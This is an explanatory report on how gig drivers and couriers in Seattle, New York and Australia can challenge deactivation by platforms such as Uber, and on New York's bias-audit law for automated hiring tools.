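The Amsterdam drivers went to court mainly to learn why Uber had removed them, and no judge there tested whether they had committed fraud. In July 2021 Seattle began letting Uber and Lyft drivers challenge the deactivation itself before an outside arbitrator instead of a court. Its Deactivation Rights Ordinance was the first American law to give drivers this right. The right covered deactivations in general, so a company could not end a case by showing that a human had taken part in the decision.

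### Seattle's Driver Resolution Center

The city also paid for representation. The Drivers Union, a nonprofit affiliated with Teamsters Local 117, ran the Driver Resolution Center from July 2021 to January 2023. The center had a small legal team and staff, many of them current or former drivers, who spoke 14 languages. They looked for drivers in airport waiting lots, mosques and churches, and called hundreds a week.

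Drivers Union's *2021 Annual Narrative Report* covers the centre's first six months, when it represented 479 drivers and got 140 accounts (29%) reactivated. The share is low probably because many cases were still open at year's end. Background checks and customer complaints each accounted for 27.4% of the cases, and problems with documents for 18.2%. Another 5.6% of the drivers had lost their accounts over low star ratings.

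In one case, a couple from Gambia bought a $50,000 car to take turns driving. A mechanic wrote 2021 instead of 2022 on the inspection form, and the company deactivated the account for "fraudulent documents". The couple submitted a corrected form through the company's internal appeal but were told the decision was final. When the union sent the evidence, the company reversed the decision and apologised.

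Another driver, from Afghanistan, could get no explanation. The union's lawyers eventually found that the company had flagged a driving incident on a particular weekday. Once he knew the date, he was able to prove that he had been driving only at weekends. The union complained that, despite the ordinance, companies were giving drivers less and less information and often cited only a "violation of community guidelines".

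Because the centre handled so many cases, its staff could also see patterns across them, which the Australian tribunal members who rejected Robodebt debts one by one could not. The staff realised that King County, which includes Seattle, had in effect stopped processing drivers' permits for four months, leaving people without documents they needed to work. The union helped secure a temporary halt to permit enforcement at the airport. This changed how public officials enforced a rule, but it is unclear whether Uber or Lyft changed their own systems because of the centre's cases.

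### What the 80% reinstatement figure means

The best evidence on the centre is a University of Washington study, *Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023). It draws on 1,420 cases that the centre handled between July 2021 and January 2023, a survey of 134 drivers, and focus groups with 16. The Drivers Union helped the researchers reach drivers but did not fund the work, according to *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023). The university and the think tank New America paid for it.

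About 80% of the drivers whom the union assisted got their accounts back, after a median suspension of 111 days. That is a long time to go without income that 87% of survey respondents said they relied on for basic needs. Anwar Abdella had driven for Uber for almost ten years when two drunk passengers attacked him and then called the police. The police dropped the case, but Uber took nearly 11 months to reactivate his account.

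It is unclear how drivers without representation fared. Lyft objected that the study looked only at the centre's cases and ignored other ways drivers could request a review. The researchers said that the companies' call centres and local offices were often unhelpful and could be particularly hard to navigate for immigrant drivers whose first language was not English. That is plausible and fits the Gambian couple's experience, but without a reinstatement rate for people who appealed alone, nobody can say how much of the 80% was due to the union.

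The 80% figure is a reversal rate for one group of cases, so it can't be used as the error rate for all deactivations, though people often quote it that way. Drivers who knew they had broken the rules had less reason to seek help, and the union appears to have screened those who sought it. Of the 2,962 drivers who used its services in 2021, for all sorts of problems, the union identified 560 as having lost their accounts unfairly.

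Getting an account back also doesn't prove that the company was wrong to suspend it. More than half of the cases in the study concerned what Schwartz called "minor" issues, such as an expired licence, a scanned document where the company wanted the original, or a false result in a background check. A false result is an error, but a company may have to block a driver whose licence has expired until the driver renews it.

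Suppose companies deactivate 5,000 drivers, 1,000 go to the centre, and 800 return to work, half of them by renewing their paperwork. The companies wrongly deactivated the other 400. The error rate is 8% if all the remaining decisions were right, and 88% if the companies were also wrong about all 4,000 drivers who never went to the centre.

The study also found that companies deactivated drivers of colour and white drivers at similar rates, but drivers of colour were more likely to get their accounts back. Schwartz and colleagues concluded that companies were deactivating drivers of colour more often over problems that could be resolved. Alternatively, the centre's help may have made more difference to drivers of colour. Many were immigrants who had struggled with the companies' English-language support, and the union could argue their cases for them.

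### The statewide system and the agreement with Uber

A 2022 state law, supported by Uber, Lyft and the Drivers Union, replaced Seattle's system with a statewide one. The union now runs a Driver Resource Center for all of Washington. Under the rules in Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*, drivers can appeal if a company blocks or restricts their access for at least three consecutive days, unless one of several exclusions applies.

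When a company deactivates a driver's account, it must notify the driver by email and through another accessible system. The notice must give the reason, the policy the driver violated, and either the steps to restore access or confirmation that the deactivation is permanent. It must also tell the driver about the right to appeal and how to contact the centre. A driver who reads the notice learns of the decision, the reason and a source of free help at the same time, unlike most claimants in Michigan.

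In 2023 Uber became the first company to sign an agreement with the centre on how appeals would work. The agreement covered about 35,000 drivers, according to GeekWire. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries described the steps when it announced the deal:

1. The driver appeals through the centre. Uber has two weeks to answer requests for information about the deactivation.
2. Uber and the centre try to settle the dispute informally within 30 days.
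3. If they fail, a formal process begins in which Uber must show "just cause", meaning a fair and sufficient reason for removing the driver.
4. If they still disagree, a third party resolves the dispute.

Drivers can also recover earnings lost through a wrongful deactivation. A driver who earned $800 a week would have lost about $12,700 over 111 days, the median suspension in the Seattle study. To claim the money, drivers must show what they would probably have earned, which union staff used to calculate by hand from past earnings records.

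Researchers spent six months with the union building a tool to do the calculation. *FareShare* (2025) reports that the tool cut the time needed by more than 95% and produced reports that lawyers could use in arbitration. In three months of use, 178 people signed up for accounts, which shows some demand but not how many drivers received any money. There appear to be no published figures on how many drivers have appealed under the statewide system or how many have won.

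### Accusations that drivers cannot appeal

Washington excludes deactivations related to allegations of physical or sexual assault, harassment, discrimination or deliberate fraud. The only estimate of how many cases this removes comes from the centre's first six months. Companies had alleged "egregious misconduct" against about 14% of the drivers it represented, including 3.2% accused of sexual or violent misconduct. These categories don't exactly match the state's exclusions, but they suggest the exclusions would have removed at most about one in seven of the centre's cases.

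The share of all deactivations could be much larger, because people accused of serious misconduct may have been less likely to seek the union's help, or to get it. Allegations of fraudulent activity made up only 0.6% of the centre's cases in 2021, but Uber says its permanent deactivations in New York are "largely due to fraudulent activity and safety incidents". If that is also true in Washington, many drivers who permanently lose their accounts may have no right to appeal.

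The exclusion also depends on what the company alleges, before any independent check. The Gambian couple's case was about a typing error on a form, but the company called it fraud. Washington's rule covers only "willful or knowing" fraud, so the union could argue that an honest mistake doesn't qualify. That argument is harder for a driver falsely accused of deliberate fraud, because the accusation itself bars an appeal. All four drivers in the Amsterdam deactivation case would have faced this obstacle.

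The companies' main argument for treating such cases differently is passenger safety. Lyft says that a hearing could force victims to relive a traumatic event and testify against their driver. That is a good reason to suspend an accused driver immediately and protect the passenger's identity, but it doesn't justify denying the driver any independent review. The state's rule on alcohol and drugs is more careful because it blocks an appeal only while the company investigates, for up to ten business days. Uber's agreement excludes driving under the influence altogether, which the state allows because a company and the centre can agree on further exclusions.

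### New York's competing figures

New York City's two main drivers' organisations disagree about whether appeals there work. The Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber partly funds, says it got more than 4,000 drivers reinstated in 2024, or 90% of the cases it opened. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance surveyed 341 deactivated drivers and found that almost none of those who appealed had returned. Khafagy (2025) reports in *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* that the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund, a civil rights group, analysed the responses and published them in October 2025.

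| Source | Who is in the sample | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Drivers Guild, 2024 | Drivers whose cases the Guild opened, about 4,400 if its figures are right | More than 4,000 reinstated (90%) |
| Taxi Workers Alliance survey, 2025: Uber | 154 deactivated drivers who had appealed | 95% still deactivated |
| Taxi Workers Alliance survey, 2025: Lyft | 86 deactivated drivers who had appealed | 98% still deactivated |
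| Schwartz and colleagues, Seattle, 2021–23 | Drivers whom the Drivers Union assisted | About 80% reinstated |

Both New York figures could be accurate, because they describe different people. A Guild spokesperson told Wishnia, in *NYC App-Based Drivers*, that drivers often get what the companies call a "permanent" deactivation for a late vehicle inspection or a missing licence document, and can return once they fix the problem. Uber said it could not confirm the figure of 4,000, which might include people it had deactivated more than a year earlier. The review panel that Uber developed with the Guild is also closed to drivers accused of crimes such as theft or assault, who would presumably be the hardest to reinstate.

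The Guild's count of reinstated drivers seems to include more than disputed dismissals. Uber says it permanently deactivated fewer than 2% of its New York drivers in the first half of 2025, which Wishnia puts at about 1,500 people. At that rate, Uber would permanently deactivate roughly 3,000 drivers a year, fewer than the Guild says it got reinstated in 2024.

The survey has the opposite problem because it recruited people as deactivated drivers, and someone who appealed and was back at work a week later had little reason to take part. The Alliance, which was campaigning for a law against unfair deactivations, collected the responses itself, and it is unclear how it chose whom to ask. The 95% is therefore a poor estimate of how often appeals fail. Lyft called the findings unrepresentative, and the Guild suggested, without giving evidence, that the Alliance, its rival, might have been the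 victim of "some kind of fraud".

The survey is more useful on what the companies told drivers. About 70% of drivers deactivated by Uber and 76% of those deactivated by Lyft said they got no prior notice. Among drivers who lost their accounts over customer complaints, 42% at Uber and 33% at Lyft said the company never told them when the incident happened. The Afghan driver in Seattle needed that information to win.

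Uber changed its procedure in June 2025, while the city council was considering a bill on deactivation, though it is unclear whether the bill prompted the change. When a passenger complains, the app now shows the driver a banner for seven days, and the driver can respond through an online form. The notice gives a brief description and a date, which is enough for some drivers to find dashcam footage. The new procedure applies even to drivers who would never have appealed.

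*Driven Out By AI*, a larger, nationwide survey by Action Center on Race and the Economy, covers 727 drivers whom ride-hailing companies had deactivated in the previous five years. It describes the appeals process as "broken". The group campaigns for reform, and it is unclear how it found the drivers. Because it surveyed only deactivated drivers, the results can't show how common wrongful deactivation is.

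### New York's two laws

New York City has passed two laws on deactivation, but workers can't yet use either. Local Law 52, which covers ride-hailing drivers, was the first to reach the courts. The council approved it 40 to 7 in December 2025 and overrode Mayor Eric Adams's veto the next month.

The law requires companies to have just cause, a genuine economic reason or a legal obligation before they deactivate a driver, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 276* (2024). They must generally give advance notice, but can act immediately in cases of fraud, account sharing or alleged egregious misconduct such as violence. A driver could try to resolve the dispute with the company or ask the city's consumer and worker protection department to investigate. If the department found the deactivation wrongful, the driver would be entitled to reinstatement and back pay. Unlike Washington's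 system, the law would let a driver accused of assault or fraud seek an independent review after being deactivated.

Uber and Lyft sued in June 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law* (2026) reports that they objected to the 14-day notice period, to giving accused drivers details of passengers' complaints, and to bearing the burden of proof when drivers challenged them. Uber had reason to worry about dangerous drivers, since it faced 3,571 lawsuits in a single federal court at the time over alleged sexual misconduct by drivers across the country. But the exception for egregious misconduct would have let it remove such drivers at once.

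The companies had a stronger objection to how the law treated past deactivations. Drivers whom they had deactivated since 2019 might be able to return solely because they had not received a notice that no law required at the time. Quartz (2026) reports that thousands of drivers could seek reinstatement. Some of them may have been dangerous, and the lack of a notice is not evidence either way.

In July, a week before the law was due to take effect, federal judge Gregory Woods blocked the city from enforcing it while the case continues. *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice Before Firing* (Wiessner, 2026) reports that Woods found the law would probably violate the constitutional protection of contracts. He wrote that it severely impaired the companies' agreements with drivers in order to protect "a narrow class of drivers", without serving a broad enough public interest.

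This reasoning understates how many drivers benefit. Few lose their accounts in any year, but the threat of losing them affects many others. In the Seattle focus groups, drivers said fear of deactivation discouraged them from reporting unsafe conditions, including abuse by passengers. Unions and workers' groups have asked the federal appeals court to lift the block, according to Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*.

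The second law, Local Law 34, covers delivery workers and is due to take effect in January 2027. Lebowitz (2026), in *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections*, writes that it requires 120 days' notice of a permanent deactivation, a reason, lesser penalties before deactivation and an independent appeals process. On October 28, 2026, Uber, Instacart and Amazon sued to stop it. Uber argues, as it did in Amsterdam, that explaining fraud decisions would teach couriers how to avoid detection. Instacart says that even limited details could let a worker identify the customer who complained.

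During the dispute, Instacart has said that it deactivated about 5% of its New York workers in the past year, or around 600 people. Amazon has given a rate of 2.9%, or about 2,100 of the 73,400 people who deliver for it in their own cars. These figures don't include how many of those people appealed or how many deactivations were mistaken.

### Seattle's 2025 law for delivery and other app-based workers

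Seattle passed a separate ordinance in 2023 for other app-based workers, such as couriers for DoorDash, Uber Eats and Instacart. It took effect in January 2025. A worker qualifies if at least a quarter of their recent work was in Seattle or if the incident behind the deactivation happened there, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' complaint form.

The ordinance regulates how companies deactivate workers and limits their reasons for doing so. Companies must publish their deactivation rules, which must be reasonably related to safe and efficient operations. Uber now tells couriers in Seattle that it can't deactivate them for turning down offers, for the hours they work, or solely because of their average customer rating. This is the clearest system change in either state, and it came from legislation and protects even couriers who never appeal.

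The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance* requires companies to notify workers before most deactivations and provide the records that support the decision. A worker has 90 days from the notice to challenge the decision through the company's internal process. The worker can sue after the company's first response or 14 days after submitting the challenge, whichever comes first.

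Until June 2027, the city can investigate only whether the company followed the required steps, such as giving notice and handing over records, not whether it had a permissible reason. A courier who receives a proper notice containing a false accusation must therefore persuade the company or go to court. Few couriers can afford a lawsuit over a delivery job, so for most of them the company still makes the final decision on the facts. Australia, by comparison, now lets some platform workers take such disputes to a national tribunal.

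Uber and Instacart challenged the ordinance before it took effect, arguing that it violated their freedom of speech and was too vague. On March 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to block it. Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (2026) explains that the judges saw deactivating an account as conduct rather than speech, and found the rules on safety and efficiency clear enough. The panel was divided and ruled only on whether to suspend the law during the lawsuit, according to The Race to the Bottom's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Seattle's App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*. The court's reasoning also doesn't address the argument about contracts that succeeded in New York.

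By the time of the ruling, 249 workers had asked the city about the ordinance. City staff had helped more than 30 get their accounts back and had made companies repeat the deactivation process in more than 20 cases. These numbers are small for 14 months, given that Seattle's earlier centre handled 1,420 cases in 19 months. The comparison is rough, because the centre served different workers, started with a backlog and could argue that a deactivation was unjustified. But the centre also employed people to find and represent drivers, while the city has relied on couriers to come forward.

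The Seattle Office of Labor Standards announced in *Seattle Invests in Gig Workers to Ensure They Know Their Rights* (2026) $534,000 over two years for two organisations to teach workers about the city's laws on deactivation and minimum pay. The money comes from a fee on the platforms. This may lead to more complaints, but workers who want to dispute the reason for a deactivation will still need someone to represent them.

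The companies have also had to send the city quarterly data since July 2025. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Reporting Guide for Network Companies* includes instructions for counting workers and measuring how long deactivations last. The city doesn't appear to have published any of the data. If it released the number of deactivations, outsiders could at least compare it with the number of workers who ask for help.

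## Australia's tribunal for workers removed from platforms

Since February 26, 2025, drivers and couriers in Australia have been able to challenge the reason for their removal from a platform before the Fair Work Commission, the national tribunal that also hears unfair-dismissal claims. The Commission can order the platform to restore a worker's account and pay lost earnings. In Seattle, most couriers who dispute the reason for a deactivation have to persuade the company that removed them.

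### Who can apply

The right belongs to "employee-like workers", meaning contractors who work through a platform and have little of an ordinary contractor's independence. They must generally meet two of three conditions: weak bargaining power, pay no higher than a comparable employee's, and little authority over how they do the work. They must also earn less than a set threshold and have worked through the platform regularly for at least six months.

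According to the Minister for Employment and Workplace Relations' *Explanatory Statement, Fair Work (Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code) Instrument 2024* (2024), work counts as regular if it averages 60 paid hours a month or if the worker does paid work on three days a week. Time spent waiting for the next job doesn't count towards the 60 hours. Other patterns can qualify, but in one example a courier doesn't qualify after working five times between January and May and then at least 15 hours a week in June. If the platform removed that courier in July, the Commission could do nothing, even if the reason was poor. The Commission also can't help a new full-time driver who is removed in the first six months.

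Workers have 21 days to apply, and the Commission can extend the deadline only in exceptional circumstances. A short deadline does less harm here than it did in Michigan, because a driver who can't log in knows at once that something has happened. But the driver also has to know that the tribunal exists. The minister's statement lists what a platform must put in its final notice, and the right to appeal is not on the list, unlike in Washington State. In the three Australian cases described below, Uber wrote "This decision is final" in its final notice to the worker.

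### The Deactivation Code

Before removing a worker for conduct or capacity, a platform should follow the Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code, which sets out these steps:

1. The platform warns the worker, unless the problem is serious enough to justify suspending the account immediately.
2. If it is still considering removal, it sends a preliminary deactivation notice with the reason. The worker can respond and ask to speak to a representative. A union official or friend can help, but not a lawyer acting professionally.
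3. A human representative considers the response, and the platform makes any further inquiries that are reasonable.
4. The platform either lifts the suspension or sends a final deactivation notice with the reason.

Each notice must contain enough information for a reasonable person to understand it. A platform can withhold information about someone if it reasonably believes that disclosure would put that person at risk.

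Following the Code is a complete defence, because the Commission can't find a deactivation unfair if the platform complied. What a platform has to prove therefore depends on how it went about removing the worker:

| The platform's position | What it has to show |
|---|---|
| It followed the Code | A valid reason, and reasonable grounds for believing the facts behind it |
| It removed the worker for serious misconduct, for which the Code's steps are not required | That the misconduct happened |
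| It should have followed the Code and did not | That it had a valid reason, which usually means proving the conduct happened |
| It suspended the worker for no more than seven business days | Reasonable grounds for believing there was a problem such as fraud or a safety risk |

The Code requires platforms to give workers a chance to respond before it removes them, but it leaves some wrong decisions in place. For example, if a passenger falsely claims that a driver shouted at her, and the platform follows every required step and reasonably believes her, the driver loses and the Commission never decides whether he shouted. If he doesn't respond to the preliminary notice, the platform may treat the complaint as established, provided that it would justify removal if true.

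The exception for serious misconduct is narrower than Washington's, because a worker accused of it can still apply to the tribunal, and the platform has to prove the accusation.

### Hotak and early reactivation

Uber tested the limits of the new right in *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), a ruling by a three-member Full Bench of the Fair Work Commission. Rasier Pacific is one of Uber's Australian companies.

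Hotak had driven for Uber for more than four years and had a rating of 4.99 out of 5 from over 6,000 trips. Late on March 24, 2025, he picked up three passengers in Adelaide. One of them complained that he had threatened them with a baseball bat. Hotak denied it. He said he had told them to stop using drugs and get out, and that they then attacked him from behind. He called the emergency number and made a police report.

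Uber suspended him that day and deactivated him on April 8. He applied to the Commission the next day, and the Transport Workers' Union filed a replacement application on April 24. On May 19, just before it filed its response, Uber restored his account. It conceded that it could not show the deactivation was fair and that it had not given him a discussion he was entitled to. But it argued the Commission could no longer order any remedy.

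Uber relied on the wording of the Fair Work Act, which describes a deactivated worker as someone who "is no longer able" to work through the platform, but Hotak was working again. The Act bars the Commission from awarding compensation and lets it order lost pay only if it also orders reactivation. Uber reasoned that if there was nothing to reactivate, the Commission could not order lost pay either.

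The Full Bench held that deactivation is an event, so a worker can still challenge it after the platform restores their account. It pointed out that the Act specifically protects some suspensions of up to seven business days from challenge, which would be pointless if restoring an account always ended the case. The Bench also thought Uber's reading would "risk incentivising tactical reinstatements to avoid scrutiny or accountability".

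The Bench then found that Hotak still needed an order, because regaining access to the app had not fully restored his position. The gap had interrupted his six months of regular work, so Uber could have removed him again before he regained the right to apply. It was also unclear whether he was working under his old contract. The order treated him as having worked throughout the gap and required Uber to offer him the same terms as before. The Bench refused to make Uber delete the bad reviews from March 24, because he would have had them even if Uber had not deactivated him.

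Because there was a reactivation order, the Bench could also consider the worker's lost pay. It started with his average weekly earnings before the suspension and subtracted costs he had avoided, such as fuel and Uber's fees. It did not subtract his earnings as a security guard, because he would have done that work anyway. It left Uber and the union to agree on the amount.

Platforms still have a reason to correct mistakes quickly, because lost pay stops building up once they reactivate the worker. Uber restored Hotak's account 41 days after deactivating it. If it had waited for the ruling, it would have owed him for 168 days. A late correction doesn't spare a platform from paying for the weeks the worker lost. But a platform can still avoid a ruling by restoring the account and paying in full, much as the government avoided one in Masterton's Robodebt case. This is good for the worker but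 leaves others without a precedent.

### Al Hussein and Khan

Two later cases, both decided by Commissioner Sloan, involved complaints of sexual misconduct. Neither worker had a lawyer, and both won.

Anwar Al Hussein had completed more than 20,000 Uber trips in nearly nine years. In May 2025, police asked Uber for information about a complaint, and an Uber employee phoned the person who had booked the ride for a friend. That person said the friend had reported that the driver hugged and kissed her without her consent. Minutes later, Uber phoned Al Hussein and told him that he "may have made unwanted sexual contact", but didn't mention a hug or a kiss. He denied it. He later asked three times for the discussion that the Code guarantees, but nobody called him.

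Uber argued that this was serious misconduct. According to the Fair Work Commission's *Anwar Kareem Al Hussein v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), Uber's evidence about the May trip was mainly a record of the call with the friend. It had no statement from the passenger and no evidence of what anyone had told the police. Uber did not have the employee who made the call testify to confirm the record. It also had location data showing that Al Hussein stayed near the drop-off point for 21 minutes. He said he had been waiting for another job, and Uber had never asked him about it. Sloan found that Uber had not proved the misconduct and ordered Uber to restore his account.

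Zeeshan Khan delivered for Uber Eats. In August 2024, a customer complained that he had offered her $100 for a kiss and refused to leave. Uber warned him and let him continue. In July 2025, another customer complained that he had asked at 1 a.m. whether she was alone and whether she had family nearby, and had wanted her Snapchat details. Uber told him only that someone had objected to "personal questions" on July 16. Khan, who had made 15 to 20 deliveries that night, guessed that the complaint came from a drunk man and defended himself on that basis, because Uber did not tell him the complainant was a woman.

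Just after midnight on July 20, Uber gave Khan another warning and restored his access. At 1:24 that afternoon, a different team sent him a preliminary deactivation notice for "multiple instances of sexual misconduct", and Uber removed him on July 29.

In the Fair Work Commission's *Zeeshan Aslam Khan v Portier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026), Sloan found, "very much on balance", that Khan had done what the first customer alleged. Her two messages were consistent, and location data showed that he had spent an unusually long five minutes at her address. Sloan did not find the second complaint proven, because Uber had only one message and hadn't followed it up. Uber had warned Khan about the first incident and removed him because of the second, so Sloan ordered it to take him back.

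### The dispute over passenger safety

These rulings alarmed platforms and some women's groups. *Closing Loopholes* (Booth, 2026), the draft report of an independent review of the laws behind the scheme, summarised their objections. Uber said it describes complaints in general terms because it feared that more detail would endanger the customers who made them. It also objected that the Commission tends to discount complaints unless the person who made them is available for cross-examination. WESNET, a network of women's services, warned that requiring victims to testify would retraumatise them. It cited Al Hussein's case as a sign that only a victim's own testimony would be enough.

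Khan's case contradicts that last point, since Sloan found the first complaint proven even though the customer never gave evidence. Uber's case against Al Hussein suffered because it had nothing from the passenger herself and nobody to vouch for its record of a second-hand account. A written statement from her might have changed the result. But some victims will not want to provide even that, and a platform that respects their wishes may have to take back a driver who assaulted someone. Sloan did not find that any of the complainants had lied.

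Uber had already given Al Hussein the date of the trip, so telling him that the complaint was about a hug and a kiss would have added little risk. Uber had more reason to be cautious with Khan, because details of the conversation might have let him identify the customer's address. But it could have told him that he was describing the wrong delivery, and its witness accepted at the hearing that Uber could have pointed him towards another incident.

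Uber also pointed out that the government gave platforms different advice. The minister's statement says that users generally wouldn't expect a platform to contact them to substantiate feedback, and that further questions may be inappropriate after a traumatic experience. A platform that follows this advice could have too little evidence to prove its case. However, the advice is meant for platforms that follow the Code, which need only reasonable grounds.

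Booth reports that Uber wants the reasonable-grounds test to apply more widely, so that a deactivation would not be unfair if the platform reasonably believed it had a valid reason. This would protect more passengers from drivers whose misconduct is hard to prove. It would also remove much of the incentive to follow the Code, because a platform could skip the discussion with the driver and still rely on its own belief. Hotak might have lost under that test, because Uber had a direct complaint about a weapon.

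The critics have a better argument about patterns, because similar reports from two customers who don't know each other make each report more believable. Sloan gave this little weight. Al Hussein had faced a complaint in 2019 that he asked a passenger for a kiss, but Sloan would not use it to support the 2025 allegation without better evidence of what happened in 2025. Giving the pattern more weight would not have changed Khan's case, because Sloan thought the second incident too minor to justify removal even if it had happened. It might be fairer to let platforms rely on earlier complaints if they gave the driver the details at the time. Uber had not done that for Khan in 2024, and there was little evidence that Al Hussein had ever heard about two other complaints, from 2016 and 2018.

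### How many workers apply, and how long it takes

The case numbers give a rough idea of demand. Hotak's second application, from April 24, 2025, was number 53 for the year, and Khan's, from August 1, was number 185. If the Commission numbers applications in the order they arrive, it received about nine a week in between. Seattle's Driver Resolution Center handled about 17 cases a week in a single city, though the comparison is rough because the centre sought out drivers and the Australian scheme was new. Nine a week is still a small number for a whole country, although Booth notes that people who made submissions described uptake as high.

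Three wins don't establish a reversal rate, especially since lawyers and lobbyists cite these cases for the legal points they raised. A useful rate would also have to count workers who got their accounts back before a hearing. The Transport Workers' Union says better discussions have resolved some disputes before anyone applied to the tribunal.

The Act promises "quick, flexible and informal" procedures, but even successful applicants waited months:

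| Worker | Application to ruling | Time without access to the account |
|---|---|---|
| Hotak | 152 days | 56 days, because Uber restored it early |
| Al Hussein | 121 days | up to 159 days |
| Khan | 164 days | up to 183 days |

The last column shows the time from the suspension to the date Uber restored the account or the Commission's deadline for restoring it. Al Hussein and Khan may both have waited longer than the Seattle median of 111 days, but they could expect payment for most of that time. Al Hussein had been earning about A$1,991 a week, so by the deadline he would have lost about A$40,700 in earnings before expenses.

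In all three cases, though, the calculation began on the date of the final deactivation and left out the 9 to 16 days of suspension before it. The Australian Council of Trade Unions wants lost pay to cover suspensions too. It also wants Parliament to confirm in the Act that workers can claim lost pay after an early reactivation.

### What the review recommended

Booth was asked only whether the reforms were working as Parliament intended, and she concluded in her draft that overall they were. She found it too early to judge the rules for employee-like workers and recommended reviewing them again later. She also urged the government to ensure the Commission has enough staff and money for its new work, and to find out why care and disability workers make so little use of the reforms.

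For care workers, one explanation may be that the client, not the platform, often ends the work. Women's Legal Service NSW told the review that such workers have no protection even if they have worked through the platform long enough to qualify. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Closing Loopholes Review draft report* (2026) says the final version went before Parliament on August 20, 2026.

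It is hard to tell whether the rulings have changed how Uber investigates complaints. Uber removed Khan in July 2025, before the Commission had decided either of the other two cases, so his treatment does not show that Uber ignored those rulings. In its March 2026 submission, Uber asked the government to change the legal test.

### How much of this was automated

On the evidence, software did not make or largely determine any of the three decisions. Each case began with a complaint from a person, and Uber employees spoke to Al Hussein and Khan before removing them. Software checked whether the complainants had a history of suspicious refund claims, which affected how far Uber trusted them, and supplied the location data. Al Hussein never got his discussion because his requests did not reach the staff who make those calls, a failure Uber's witness called "purely a systems error".

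It is unclear how much thought those employees gave to each case. Uber did not name the people who decided to remove Al Hussein, and its witness had to reconstruct their reasoning from company records. Uber's evidence in Amsterdam had a similar gap, but the gap matters less in Australia because the law there covers removals by both people and software.

The Code's own protection against automation is weaker. It requires a human to consider the worker's response, so a worker who doesn't respond may get no human review. JobWatch, an employment rights legal centre, told Booth's review that the Act itself does not regulate automated decisions.

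The scheme also doesn't cover most of the decisions that software makes about drivers every day. According to the minister's statement, a platform can respond to poor ratings by giving a worker lower priority for jobs, and this counts as a deactivation only if the worker can effectively no longer work. A driver whose income falls by a third because of a lower ranking would therefore probably have no case. The right to an explanation that the Amsterdam drivers won would be more useful to such a driver.

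## New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 gives job applicants no right to appeal a rejection. An employer that uses an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool. A candidate who thinks the tool wrongly rejected her can use this law only to report that the employer skipped one of those steps. She cannot use it to make the employer justify the rejection, whereas an Australian driver can make Uber justify removing him.

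The city council passed the law in November 2021, and enforcement began on July 5, 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring systems. In theory, applicants would use the audits and notices to avoid employers with biased tools, and employers would then switch to fairer tools or use none.

### What applicants can find out

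The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) requires employers to notify candidates at least ten business days before using an automated hiring tool and to list the qualifications and characteristics it will assess. If the employer's website doesn't already explain the type and source of the data the tool collects, a candidate can request this information in writing. The employer has 30 days to answer, but it doesn't have to disclose the candidate's score or how the tool produced it. The CJEU's Dun & Bradstreet ruling gives people in the EU a much stronger right to an explanation, at least for solely automated decisions.

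Employers also don't have to tell applicants that the tool rejected them. The notice comes before the decision and can be a general statement on the careers page, which someone applying through LinkedIn may never open. Employers have to notify only city residents, so a commuter from New Jersey applying for the same job may get no notice.

The notice must also explain how to request an alternative selection process. DLA Piper, in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), calls this a right to "opt out". Wright and colleagues read the law as letting employers refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, requires an alternative. The city's rule, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), supports their reading because it states that employers need not offer an alternative. An applicant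 whose request is refused can avoid the tool only by not applying.

### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses techniques such as machine learning or statistical modelling to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if the result will "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rule, a tool meets that condition in any of three situations:

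- the employer relies on the tool's output alone;
- the employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- the employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion it reached in another way, including a human's decision.

An employer that gives the tool's score a weight of 40%, a recruiter's opinion 40% and work experience 20% needs no audit, because the score doesn't outweigh every other criterion. If the employer moves one percentage point from the recruiter to the tool, it needs one. Two employers using the same product can therefore have different duties, and an applicant can't see the weights. Consumer Reports, in *New Research*, adds that a hiring manager may in practice focus most on a score that officially counts no more than anything else. It is not clear how anyone outside the company would find out.

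The law covers early screening. If software alone decides who gets an interview, the employer needs an audit even if a person makes the final choice. But the law doesn't apply when an employer uses software to search a database of CVs and invite people to apply, because those people aren't yet candidates for a specific job.

### What a bias audit measures

For a tool that chooses which applicants advance, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who advance. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The auditor also calculates these ratios by race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women.

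US agencies that enforce discrimination law use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. They generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, although it doesn't prove illegal discrimination. The women's ratio in the example just meets the threshold. If 39 had advanced instead of 40, it would be 0.78.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirmed in its *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) guidance that employers don't have to act on an audit's results, though other laws still forbid discrimination. In one worked example in the Rules of the City of New York, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33 on a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". The employer could publish that result and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144.

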